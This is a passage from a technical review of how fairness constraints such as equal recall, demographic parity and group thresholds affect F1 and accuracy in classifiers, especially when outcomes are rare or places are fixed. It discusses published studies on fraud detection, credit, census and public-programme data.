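F1 rose from near zero for three of the four models. Flagging everybody would give an F1 of 0.02, so 0.18 is a real but modest improvement. For logistic regression, the best setting found by the search left the share of fraud in the training data unchanged, so its gain cannot come from balancing the outcomes and probably comes from the lower cut-off. Naive Bayes, the only model that already flagged a useful number of people, got worse.

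### The empty solution

A model that flags nobody has a selection rate, recall and false positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but its F1 is 0. The ratio of selection rates between groups is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the support vector machine in the table has no flagging ratio.

A model that never refers a patient has no gap between groups, but when the outcome is common, its low accuracy makes it easy to spot. In the hospital example, its accuracy would be 0.60 at a 40% base rate, far below the original model's 0.835. At a 2% base rate, its accuracy would be 0.98, higher than the original model's 0.92 and the adjusted model's 0.85, so a developer looking for the most accurate model with no gap would choose it.

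Equal opportunity, which requires equal recall across groups, can greatly lower F1 when positives are rare. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people contain 30 positives each. In the first group, all 30 are among 50 people with distinctive records, each with a 60% chance of being a positive. In the second group, the records are uninformative and everybody has a 3% chance. The most accurate unconstrained model flags the 50 people, for an accuracy of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.545. To match the first group's recall in the second group, a model must flag the same share of the whole second group, which adds about 32 false alarms for each positive found. The most accurate model with equal recall flags nobody. The equal-recall model with the highest F1 flags the 50 people and the entire second group, and its F1 is only 0.108.

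*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, no predictor that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant answer. It also gives a condition under which a predictor can do both. The two groups above don't allow this because the records are much more informative about one of them, so better data on the other group would help more than a better algorithm.

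Training can also produce models that always predict the same class, even when this is avoidable. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) describes a method that trains many models at once and tunes them for several goals. On celebrity photographs, with accuracy and fairness as the goals, many of the models did this and got a perfect fairness score. Requiring every model to be more accurate than a constant prediction reduced the number of such models but improved the overall results only slightly.

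Yalcin and colleagues applied a fairness method called learning fair representations to the bank records with their natural fraud rate, and it flagged nobody in the test data. Balancing only the age groups did not help.

A rare outcome also makes a fairness regulariser harder to tune. Song and colleagues worked out when a common version, a logistic regression with a penalty on the difference in average scores, has a sensible solution. For each person, the penalised training loss aims at the probability

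η − λ(g − p),

where η is the true probability of being a positive, λ is the weight on the penalty, g is the probability that the person belongs to the group with the higher selection rate, and p is that group's share of the population. If the result is below 0 for some people, the loss has no minimum and training can always reduce it by pushing their scores lower. Suppose the groups are the same size and a person certainly belongs to the higher-rate group. The limit on λ is then 0.8 if the person has a 40% chance of being a positive, but 0.02 if the chance is 1%. In a simulation where the limit was 1.18, the error stayed small below it and rose steeply above it.

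A penalty on average scores can shrink without changing any decisions. This happens more easily when the outcome is rare, because most people's scores are near 1% and far from any cut-off.

The usual protection against models that predict only the majority class is to select models by a measure that gives such models a low score. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) lists F1 among these measures, alongside others that combine recall with the true negative rate. Only F1 also penalises the opposite failure, in which a model achieves equal recall across groups by raising thousands of false alarms.

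### How imbalance opens recall gaps

Rare positives can also create the fairness gap that an intervention has to close. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) identifies two causes of this in classifiers that apply one rule to everybody without using group membership.

One is a difference in base rates. Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B are positives. Where group B's positives have records of their own kind, they are heavily outnumbered by negatives, so the model's probabilities there stay below the cut-off and it misses them. Ma and colleagues measure the effect by asking what would change if group B had enough extra positives to match group A's base rate. A person's log-odds would rise by

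ln(1 + (R − 1) × w).

R is group A's odds of being a positive divided by group B's, here about 2, and w is group B's share of the positives with similar records. Equalizing the base rates has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.33 when all of those positives belong to group B, and no effect when they all belong to group A. It therefore mainly helps the people the original model missed.

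They would still leave the outcome rare. Making positives as common as negatives multiplies everyone's predicted odds by a further 49, which is equivalent to lowering the cut-off to between 0.01 and 0.02. Ma and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far complete balancing narrows the recall gap. The part of the bound that comes from balancing the outcomes grows as the outcome gets rarer, and is proportional to ln(49), or 3.9, at a 2% base rate and to 0.4 at 40%. But the bound shrinks if few positives score just below the cut-off, which is likely when the outcome is so rare that most positives score far below it.

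In the simulation, the training data had 3,000 people in each group. Half of group A was positive, while the number of positives in group B fell step by step from 1,500 to 30. The recall gap between the groups first widened, then narrowed at the extreme because recall was collapsing in both. A small gap on a rare outcome may therefore mean only that the model finds few or no positives in either group.

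The other cause is group size. When one group is small, the model fits the larger one, even if base rates are equal. Ma and colleagues kept half of each group positive and shrank group B from 3,000 to 60 of the 6,000 people. The recall gap between groups generally widened, while accuracy, F1 and MCC stayed comparatively stable.

### Resampling and synthetic records

Because imbalance contributes to the gap, a natural remedy is to balance the training data, either by reweighting existing records or by adding artificial positives. SMOTE creates artificial positives by interpolating between similar real ones, and CTGAN trains a neural network to imitate real records. Ma and colleagues note that with unlimited data, adding perfect artificial records is the same as reweighting.

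In one of their simulations, a third of the 9,000 training records were positives, split unevenly between the two groups. The figures are averages over 200 runs.

| Training data | Recall gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.0 | 0.619 |
| Balanced by reweighting | 23.6 | 0.735 |
| Balanced with SMOTE | 21.4 | 0.756 |
| SMOTE, with amounts chosen by the researchers' search | 14.5 | 0.753 |

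Fairness and accuracy both improved after the training data was balanced, but the test set had equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group, so balancing also made the training data more like the test data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model trained on unchanged data may still be more accurate on the true population.

When an outcome is rare, complete balancing, as in Fair-SMOTE, can put the cut-off far below the one that maximizes F1. It moves the cut-off to each group's base rate. If 2% of a group are positives, the model flags people with a 3% chance of being positive, whereas the best cut-off for F1 would be 15% if the best achievable F1 were 0.30.

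In their first experiment, Yalcin and colleagues balanced the bank data completely by age and outcome, applied learning fair representations, and got a recall of 0.53, a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04. They report F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.79 for the ordinary classifiers after the same balancing, but these cannot come from test data with 1.1% fraud. The logistic regression had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.76, which would mean an accuracy above 0.99 at that fraud rate, but the reported accuracy is 0.76. These figures fit a test set that is half fraud. The later results of 0.17 to 0.19, on data with the natural fraud rate, are more reliable.

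In *Analyzing the Trade-off Between Fairness and Model Performance in Supervised Learning*, Silva and Berton predicted diagnoses from the laboratory results of intensive care patients. For heart failure, with sex as the protected attribute, removing the correlation between features and sex lowered F1 by 0 to 1.6 points. Equalized odds post-processing lowered F1 by 2.1 to 4.8 points and accuracy by 2.1 to 5.6 points.

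These losses are modest, and F1 and accuracy fell by nearly the same amounts, which is typical when test data has about as many positives as negatives. Silva and Berton balanced their data with SMOTE, then deleted records surrounded by the other class. They write in one place that they resampled only the training data, and in another that they split the data after balancing it. If they also balanced the test set and removed its hardest cases, the losses on ordinary patients could be much larger.

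Moving the cut-off may work as well as adding artificial records. Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, compared the two on 30,000 credit card customers, 22.1% of whom defaulted. For logistic regression, separate cut-offs for men and women raised balanced accuracy from 0.603 to 0.687, while artificial records raised it to 0.650 when made with SMOTE and 0.619 with CTGAN. The comparison favoured the cut-offs, because Gittlin tuned them for balanced accuracy but kept the default cut-off for the models trained on artificial data. When those models also had tuned cut-offs, SMOTE scored 0.663 and CTGAN 0.676, which removed most of CTGAN's disadvantage. Gittlin reports no F1 scores and cautions that artificial records might help more when imbalance is extreme.

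An experiment on card fraud gives little support to the hope that synthetic examples can make up for a shortage of real ones. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) trained CTGAN on 12,398 real frauds and added synthetic ones until the classes were roughly balanced. Every model retrained on the enlarged data got worse. The paper warns against generalising from one configuration, and it did not test fairness. But if CTGAN could not produce useful frauds from more than 12,000 examples, it is unlikely to do so from the few dozen that a small group may contain.

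### Too few positives to measure a gap

As with the sepsis data, recall is unreliable for a group with few positives, however large the group is. With one positive in each group, the recall gap can only be 0 or 100 points. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) examined this by listing all 553 million possible sets of classifier results for 56 people in two groups. Gaps in recall and precision were more sensitive to imbalance than gaps in accuracy. Some gaps were undefined, as the recall gap is when a group has no positives.

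A fairness gap closed in training may reopen on new people. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on an imbalanced set of celebrity photographs. The equalized odds gap changed more than ten times as much between training and test data as the error rate did. In their analysis, each combination of group and outcome adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so a combination with 100 people adds ten times as much error as one with 10,000.

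The bank fraud study had the same problem. Yalcin and colleagues ran their search on a sample of 5,000 records and evaluated each setting on 1,000 of them, which would contain about 11 frauds at the overall rate. On those records, the flagging ratios for logistic regression, the random forest and the support vector machine were between 0.99 and 1.00, almost perfect parity. On the 100,000 test records, the ratios were between 0.51 and 0.58, so the models flagged older customers about half as often as younger ones, although older customers committed fraud 3.5 times as often.

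Evidence about how much fairness interventions lower F1 is thinnest where the outcome is rarest. The bank fraud study is the only one of these experiments that reports F1 at a base rate near 1%, and a neural network generated its records from private data. Song and colleagues' credit data are real but include only about 2,070 borrowers under 25, the protected group. If they defaulted at the overall rate, each of the five test sets would contain about 28 young defaulters. Lett and colleagues' children's hospital data included 11 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients before the researchers set half the data aside for testing.

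Only much larger samples can solve this problem. Estimating a recall of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 positive cases from the group. At a 1% base rate, the test data alone must include about 37,000 members of the group. At 0.17%, the fraud rate in one public data set that Yalcin and colleagues cite, the number rises to more than 200,000.

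## How much of the measured loss comes from the method or the comparison?

Part of a measured loss of accuracy or F1 is unavoidable when groups differ, and part comes from the developer's choice of method. A third part can come from the comparison, if the two models differ in more than the fairness intervention. Researchers can separate these causes only if they change one thing at a time, but many comparisons change several things at once.

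### Unequal models and unequal gaps

Group thresholds are among the simplest fairness interventions. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) note that researchers widely assume more sophisticated methods do better, but argue that two errors distort the comparisons behind this belief.

One error is to compare fairness methods built on different models. Suppose a researcher applies group thresholds to a logistic regression, and its accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.76. A new fairness method reaches 0.79 with the same gap between groups, but it uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and often predicts better. If gradient boosting reaches 0.82 with no fairness requirement and 0.80 with group thresholds, the new method is three points better than thresholds on logistic regression but one point worse than thresholds on gradient boosting.

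The second error is to compare methods that leave different gaps. Developers usually set group thresholds to remove a gap completely, while many other methods only shrink it. In the example with three bands of borrowers, exact equalized odds lowered accuracy from 0.825 to 0.800 and F1 from 0.774 to 0.762. If the bank accepts gaps of up to 5 points in recall and in the false positive rate, it only has to flag about 92 more people, all from group D's middle band. Accuracy then falls only to 0.816, and F1 rises slightly from 0.774 to 0.776 instead of falling.

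*Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta, 2019) compares two ways of making selection rates more equal across groups. One sets a separate threshold for each group, aiming for exact demographic parity. The other is a training method that makes selection rates as equal as possible while allowing at most 10% more errors than an unconstrained model. On the law-school data, which records who passed the US bar exam, the thresholds increased the number of errors by 45% and the training method by 12%. But the thresholds removed almost all of the measured unfairness, while the training method left a substantial part of it, so the results do not show which method would make fewer errors at the same level of unfairness.

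Chen and colleagues trained the same algorithm with and without each intervention, so the F1 losses they measured do not come from a change of algorithm. But the methods left fairness gaps of very different sizes, so a small loss may mean only that the method changed little.

### Removing the constraint to compare models

Cruz and Hardt's remedy has four steps:

1. Take every trained model, whether or not it includes a fairness method, and keep its scores. For each group, choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy and ignore the gap. They call this step *unprocessing*, because it undoes the effect of a fairness constraint on the cut-offs.
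2. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
3. Choose new group thresholds for that one model at each tolerated equalized odds gap, from zero upwards in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all the original models on separate test data.

Step 3 requires a way to meet equalized odds approximately, which popular software lacked. Cruz and Hardt wrote this task as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which a computer solves here in a few seconds. Exact equality often forces the developer to randomise some decisions, because there may be no pair of plain cut-offs that gives both groups the same recall and false positive rate. In one of their examples, letting the groups' rates differ by up to 5 points made randomisation unnecessary.

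The study combined four kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. It trained each of the 20 combinations with 50 random configurations in each of 11 test settings, for 11,000 models in total. Ten of the settings came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and covered five prediction tasks (income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and moving house), each tested once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh setting was the US medical survey.

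In every setting, the most accurate model with group thresholds matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every size of equalized odds gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. No method that changed the data or the training did better, and some took far longer. The game-based training procedure needed about ten times as long as gradient boosting alone.

The most accurate model was always a version of gradient boosting, but in three of the five census tasks with four groups, that version included a fairness method. These methods had improved the scores themselves, so their benefit did not depend on using the cut-offs that came with them. The scores may have improved because some of the methods use much more computation than ordinary training.

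The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, setting a separate threshold for each group gives a classifier close to the best possible under equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of survey data. The theorem does not cover every case, and other researchers have built examples in which thresholds do worse than training with a fairness constraint.

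Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy rather than F1, tested no image or text data, and used only fairness methods that had ready-made software. Their medical survey is much smaller than the census data and gave wide confidence intervals, so the result there is weaker. They left out COMPAS because of known problems with its data.

The choice of groups also mattered. On the census income task, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 38 points with four racial groups, but 16 points when only Black and white people were included. On two other tasks with two groups, the gap was below one point before any intervention. A fairness method tested on those tasks would have almost no gap to close, so its loss would look small.

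### What later studies found

Later work supports the broader point that tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues reran a benchmark of seven fairness methods that act during training. The original benchmark used one group of training settings and found one method best overall. Ganesh and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of records in each training step) and the shape of the network. On Adult, two other methods matched or beat the original benchmark's best method under some settings. When each method used its best settings, several were competitive on almost every data set.

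Models with similar accuracy can give the same person different predictions. On the Adult dataset, this happened to about 17% of people without a fairness intervention and to between 28% and 47% with one.

Cruz and Hardt's argument relies on accurate scores for tabular data, so images are a harder test. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) carefully tuned ordinary image classifiers before comparing them with fairness methods. Their baseline was the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy achieved for each group separately, so it already took both groups into account. Most fairness methods did not reliably beat it. The exception was a combination of data augmentation techniques, which train the model on altered copies of the images. This combination often improved both accuracy and fairness. The optimiser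 (the algorithm that updates the model) and its learning rate also affected both.

One recent result partly conflicts with Cruz and Hardt's conclusion. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train a network so that the people whose decisions will change as the fairness requirement tightens have scores close to the strictest cut-offs, then apply group thresholds as usual. They compare this with group thresholds on an ordinary network, with demographic parity as the fairness criterion. They measure each trade-off curve by the area of worse outcomes it covers, so higher is better.

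| Data | Thresholds on an ordinary network | Thresholds on the specially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| Face photographs (UTKFace) | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 |

The improvement is clear on the celebrity photographs, but it is less than the standard deviation between runs on COMPAS and less than half of it on Adult. Two methods that build fairness into training, without thresholds, also scored higher than ordinary thresholds on some of the data sets.

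These results show that thresholds on an ordinary network can leave room for improvement, especially with images. They do not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the fairness criterion is different and Sakata and Fukuchi did not search hundreds of models for the most accurate one. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) mentions a proof that thresholds perform as well as training with a constraint if the scores are *multicalibrated*, which roughly means that they are accurate on average within every subset of people that the competing models could pick out.

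### One threshold method on seven data sources

A good method can seem to fail if the developer applies it in a poor set-up. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026), a study by an independent researcher, applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, consumer loans, agricultural loans, healthcare, school results and law-school records. Two evaluations used the same law-school records, so there were seven separate data sources.

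Narla trained up to three kinds of model on each dataset and examined 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The demographic parity constraint narrowed the selection-rate gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap started above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. Five of the 14 combinations came from the law-school data. Counting those data once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

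The loss of accuracy also varied widely. In one of the law-school evaluations, the constraint cut the selection-rate gap by 96% to 97% for all three models. Accuracy fell by 0.159 with gradient boosting and by 0.148 with logistic regression, but by only 0.010 with a random forest. Narla concludes that a large fairness gain does not require a large loss of accuracy.

### When the objective changes too

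These figures have a serious problem, which Narla acknowledges. The original models used the standard cut-off of 0.5, which is meant to maximise accuracy, while the threshold method chose cut-offs that maximise balanced accuracy subject to the fairness constraint. Each comparison therefore both changed the objective and added a constraint. Separating the two effects would require a third model that maximises balanced accuracy without the constraint, which Narla did not run.

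The change of objective can greatly alter a model's predictions. To maximise balanced accuracy, a model with calibrated scores should predict the positive outcome for everyone whose probability of it is above the base rate. Most students in the law-school data pass, and if 90% do, a student with an 85% chance of passing is predicted to fail. This probably explains much of the loss with gradient boosting and logistic regression. The random forest's small loss is harder to interpret. Its cut-offs may have moved less, or it may have predicted a pass for nearly everyone, which gives nearly equal selection rates and little loss of accuracy when most students pass.

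The consumer loans from Lending Club show a related effect. About 20% of these borrowers defaulted. Before the intervention, gradient boosting predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers and flagged the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile. Low-income borrowers were no better off, since the lender would refuse far more of them.

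F1 almost certainly rose. It could not have been above 0.33 at the start, when less than 4% of borrowers were flagged and 20% defaulted. With 40% flagged, it is above 0.33 if more than a quarter of the flagged borrowers default, which is only slightly better than chance. F1 and the selection ratio would both look better, although twice as many borrowers would be refused as would have defaulted.

An invented example shows how much the missing third model matters. A lender has 1,000 low-income and 1,000 high-income borrowers, divided into three bands with default probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. These bands contain 100, 400 and 500 low-income borrowers and 50, 250 and 700 high-income borrowers, respectively.

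| Rule | Low-income flagged | High-income flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.324 |
| Best balanced accuracy, no constraint | 50% | 30% | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.473 |
| Best balanced accuracy under demographic parity | 30% | 30% | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.448 |

Most of the apparent effect of fairness comes from the new objective. Comparing the last two rows, which have the same objective, shows that parity raises accuracy by 4 points and lowers F1 by 0.025. Comparing the first and last rows, which have different objectives, suggests instead that parity lowers accuracy by 9 points and raises F1 by 0.124.

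The same problem affects the finding that the method harms nearly fair models. In the agricultural loans, the selection-rate gap for gradient boosting rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. But the share of borrowers predicted to default also rose, from about 2% to 16–19%, so the gap in percentage points could be much larger. The ratio between the two business types that Narla compared moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to parity.

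### Small groups and reused training data

Narla also checked whether the five failures among the high-gap cases came from how the study measured or fitted the thresholds. The gap was the difference between the most and least favoured groups, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one decision could change the gap a lot. Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 people in the test data.

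The second check was on the thresholds, which the study had chosen on the same records that trained the model. A random forest nearly memorises its training records, so its scores for them are much closer to 0 and 1 than its scores for new people. Thresholds that equalise selection rates on the training records may not do so for anyone else. Narla chose the thresholds again on a quarter of the training data that had been held out from the model.

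These checks reversed six results, including all five high-gap failures. The figures are selection-rate gaps in percentage points before and after the constraint.

| Data and model | First result | Result after the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | small groups left out |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | small groups left out |
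| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | small groups left out |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | small groups left out |
| School maths results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | thresholds from unseen records |
| Medical survey, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 | thresholds from unseen records |

When the cut-offs were chosen on unseen records, the improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting on the school and medical data were smaller than before. Those models memorise less, and the method had a quarter fewer records for training and a small sample for choosing the cut-offs. The school data contains only 395 students, so its results are noisy under either design.

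Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more stable, but the result doesn't show how the system treats the people in them. A developer still has to look at their cases in some other way.

The 9 of 14 figure therefore understates the evidence that thresholds work when the starting gap is large, but Narla's results don't show how much thresholds lower accuracy or F1. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by choosing thresholds on a separate fifth of the data and optimising accuracy throughout.

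### Training for F1 directly

If F1 is the measure that matters, a developer could train the model to maximize F1 under the fairness constraint. Ordinary training cannot do this, because it adds up a separate loss for each person, while F1 is a ratio of totals. The effect of one more false positive on F1 depends on how many other people the model flags and how many of those it flags correctly.

Narasimhan and colleagues solve this with a game between three players, each in charge of different numbers. For every F1 score in the problem, the program keeps a stand-in for the numerator and one for the denominator. It then repeats three updates:

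1. It adjusts the model to reduce errors, with a weight on each kind of error.
2. It adjusts the stand-ins to improve F1 and meet the fairness constraint.
3. It raises the weights wherever the model's real error counts do not support the stand-ins.

The model's update uses a smooth substitute for the error counts, while the other two updates use the real counts. The final classifier is either a random mixture of a few models from the process or the single best one. When the constraint involves ratios, as F1 does, the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

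The test used linear models and a constraint that the protected group's F1 be no more than 0.01 below the other group's. Two of the baselines ignored fairness, and one of these also tuned a single cut-off for F1 on the training data. The shortfall in the table is how far the protected group's F1 was below the permitted level, so a negative number means it was above that level.

| Data | F1, trained for accuracy | F1, cut-off tuned for F1 | F1, trained with F1 constraint | Shortfall, tuned cut-off | Shortfall, with constraint |
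|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.652 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Communities and crime | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Law school | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.655 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Business listings | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.764 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Direct training narrowed the difference in F1 on all six data sets but did not raise overall F1 on any of them. The size of the loss again depends on the baseline. On Adult, the constrained model's F1 is 0.016 lower than that of the model trained for accuracy and 0.032 lower than that of the same accuracy-trained model with a tuned cut-off, so using only the first baseline would miss half of the loss. A second version of the algorithm usually left smaller shortfalls but had a lower F1. On Adult, its shortfall was 0.02 and its F1 was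 0.592.

The Wikipedia result may be a case of levelling down. The task was to recognise acceptable comments, and the protected group was comments containing the word "gay". If these are a small share of all comments, overall F1 is close to F1 on the other comments, which fell by about 0.13. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.12, so the protected comments would have gained nothing.

A model can satisfy F1 parity by performing worse on the group with the higher score. In the first loan example, group A has an F1 of 0.60 and group B has 0.73. The bank could equalise them by wrongly flagging 47 more repayers in group B, which would lower overall F1 from 0.69 to 0.60 and help nobody. F1 also depends on the base rate, so two groups can have unequal F1 scores even when the model makes errors at the same rates in both.

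The problem is easier when the fairness constraint is on selection rates or recall instead of F1, because the rule that the best cut-off is half of F1 still gives a starting point. The bank can pick a target F1, start from a cut-off of half the target, and shift it for each group to meet the constraint. It then raises the target if the resulting decisions reach it, lowers the target if they don't, and repeats the process. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) use this kind of search in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, and prove that with enough data it converges to the best classifier that satisfies the constraint. They also note that the 2019 guarantees cover only the smooth substitute problem.

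So group thresholds remain the natural way to maximise F1 under these constraints, as long as the developer chooses them for F1 rather than accuracy. In the example with three bands, a bank that maximises F1 catches every defaulter in both groups, so recall is equal without further adjustment. Its F1 is 0.780, compared with 0.776 for a bank that first maximises accuracy and then adds equal opportunity, but its accuracy is 4 points lower.

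## Does the cost shrink when the number of places is fixed?

Many of the F1 changes in the earlier experiments happened because an intervention lengthened or shortened the list of flagged people. A fixed number of places rules this out. A city with enough inspectors for 500 buildings will inspect 500 whichever fairness rule it follows, so an intervention can only change which buildings are on the list. Studies of such programmes include evidence that recall can be equalised with almost no loss, and a proof that in other conditions equalising it can remove nearly all of the programme's benefit.

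### F1 on a list of fixed length

Suppose a programme has k places and N people are eligible, P of whom are positives. If TP of the people on the list are positives, the list also contains k − TP false positives and misses P − TP positives. With k, P and N fixed, the usual measures depend only on TP:

precision = TP / k

recall = TP / P

F1 = 2TP / (k + P)

accuracy = 1 − (k + P − 2TP) / N

All four therefore rise or fall together, and the list that is best on one is best on all of them.

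With 500 places and 600 positives among 5,000 people, a precision of 0.55 means 275 positives on the list and an F1 of 550/1,100, or 0.500. If precision drops to 0.54, the list has five fewer positives and F1 falls to 540/1,100, or 0.491. Recall falls from 0.458 to 0.450 and accuracy from 0.890 to 0.888.

F1 equals precision multiplied by 2k/(k + P), so precision and F1 fall by the same percentage, here 1.8%. The falls in percentage points can differ greatly, because a list much shorter than the number of positives has a low F1 even if everyone on it is a positive. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which wanted to prepare social service plans for 150 people likely to face another criminal case. Of 415,614 people in the data, 18,374 had a new case or jail booking within six months. Among the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did, a precision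 of 73%. F1 was only 0.012, and even a perfect list would have scored 0.016. Replacing ten of the positives on the list with non-positives would lower precision by 6.7 points but F1 by only 0.1 points, so the loss is much easier to see in precision.

The Los Angeles list caught a smaller share of Hispanic positives than of Black or white ones. Bringing every group up to the highest group's recall would have taken 218 places instead of 150. This would almost certainly have raised F1, because adding people to a list raises F1 when the share of positives among them is more than half the current F1. Half of F1 was only 0.6%, and 4.4% of everyone eligible were positives, so even adding 68 people at random would probably have raised it. The increase would come from the extra places, so it would not measure how fairness itself affects F1.

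### Four public programmes

When the Los Angeles team equalised recall within the original 150 places, precision fell only slightly. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested whether this held for four other problems. Three came from work with governments. The fourth was an imagined programme. It used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers raise money for their classrooms, so that other researchers could repeat the analysis.

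| Programme | Outcome predicted | Places | Base rate | Groups compared | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | white and non-white people | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | serious violation within a year | 500 | 43% | lower- and higher-income areas | 0.47 |
| Student support, El Salvador | not returning to school next year | 10,000 | 25% | students well above the usual age for their grade, and others | 0.71 |
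| Help for DonorsChoose projects | not fully funded within four months | 1,000 | 24% | high-poverty and other schools | 0.83 |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured unfairness as the ratio of recall between groups. Their reasoning was that these programmes offer help, so the worst error is to miss somebody who needs it. They equalised recall as follows:

1. Rank the people in each group by score.
2. For each person, work out what share of the group's positives the list would catch if it stopped there.
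3. Merge the groups in order of that share and take the first k people.
4. Count how many of them come from each group, and give each group that many places in the next period.

The second step requires known outcomes, so the researchers set the number of places per group using one period, retrained the model and tested those numbers on the following period. They repeated this over 5 to 10 periods for each problem. Fixing these numbers, instead of a score cut-off, keeps the list at k people even if scores drift over time.

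Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. Rodolfa and colleagues do not report F1, but the models' precision was roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so a change of less than one point is at most about 2% of precision, and therefore at most about 2% of F1.

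They also tried picking the best model for each group separately. This did no better overall and worked less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the Johnson County population. The researchers suspect that, with so few people to judge by, the procedure chose models that looked more precise than they were and then gave the group too few places. The problem went away when they resampled the data so that more than 20% of people were Hispanic.

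Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested more methods on the same four problems in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*. Removing the protected attribute from the data made racial disparities slightly worse in Johnson County and changed nothing in San Jose. Choosing a fairer model from the many they had trained usually lowered precision considerably. Only the methods with separate cut-offs for each group consistently removed the disparities without an appreciable loss. The team and the problems were the same as in the earlier paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The starting disparities also differ between the two papers, and in the later one they range from 30% to 100%.

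A method that equalises error rates across groups at its default cut-off may not do so when a fixed number of people are selected. Rodolfa and colleagues tested a training constraint by Zafar and colleagues that equalises false negative rates, and therefore recall. When they selected the 500 people with the highest scores, recall was no more equal across groups than with an unconstrained model.

### Why exchanging people can cost little

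Suppose groups A and B each contain 300 of the 600 positives in the first example, and the list of 500 includes 165 of them from A and 110 from B. Recall is 55% in A and 37% in B. The programme then removes the 70 people from A with the lowest scores on the list and adds the 70 highest-scoring people from B who were not on it. If 28 of those removed and 27 of those added are positives, the list now includes 137 positives from each group. Recall is 46% in both groups, the total number of positives on the list falls from 275 to 274, and F1 falls from 0.500 to 0.498.

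The drop in F1 is small because people just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to be positives. The change still matters to the 28 people in A who needed help and lost their places, but F1 does not measure the harm to them.

The cost grows if B has few likely positives just below the cut-off. Let a be the share of positives among the people removed and b the share among the people added. In this example, equalising recall loses

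55 × (a − b) / (a + b)

positives, where 55 is the original difference between the groups. If a is 40% and b is only 15%, the programme has to exchange 100 people and loses 25 positives. F1 then falls to 0.455. The starting disparity is the same in both versions, so a large disparity does not by itself imply a large cost.

Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, though they did not test it. They suggest that a short list has a high cut-off, with positives common on both sides of it, and that equalising longer lists might reduce accuracy more.

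### How far the result carries

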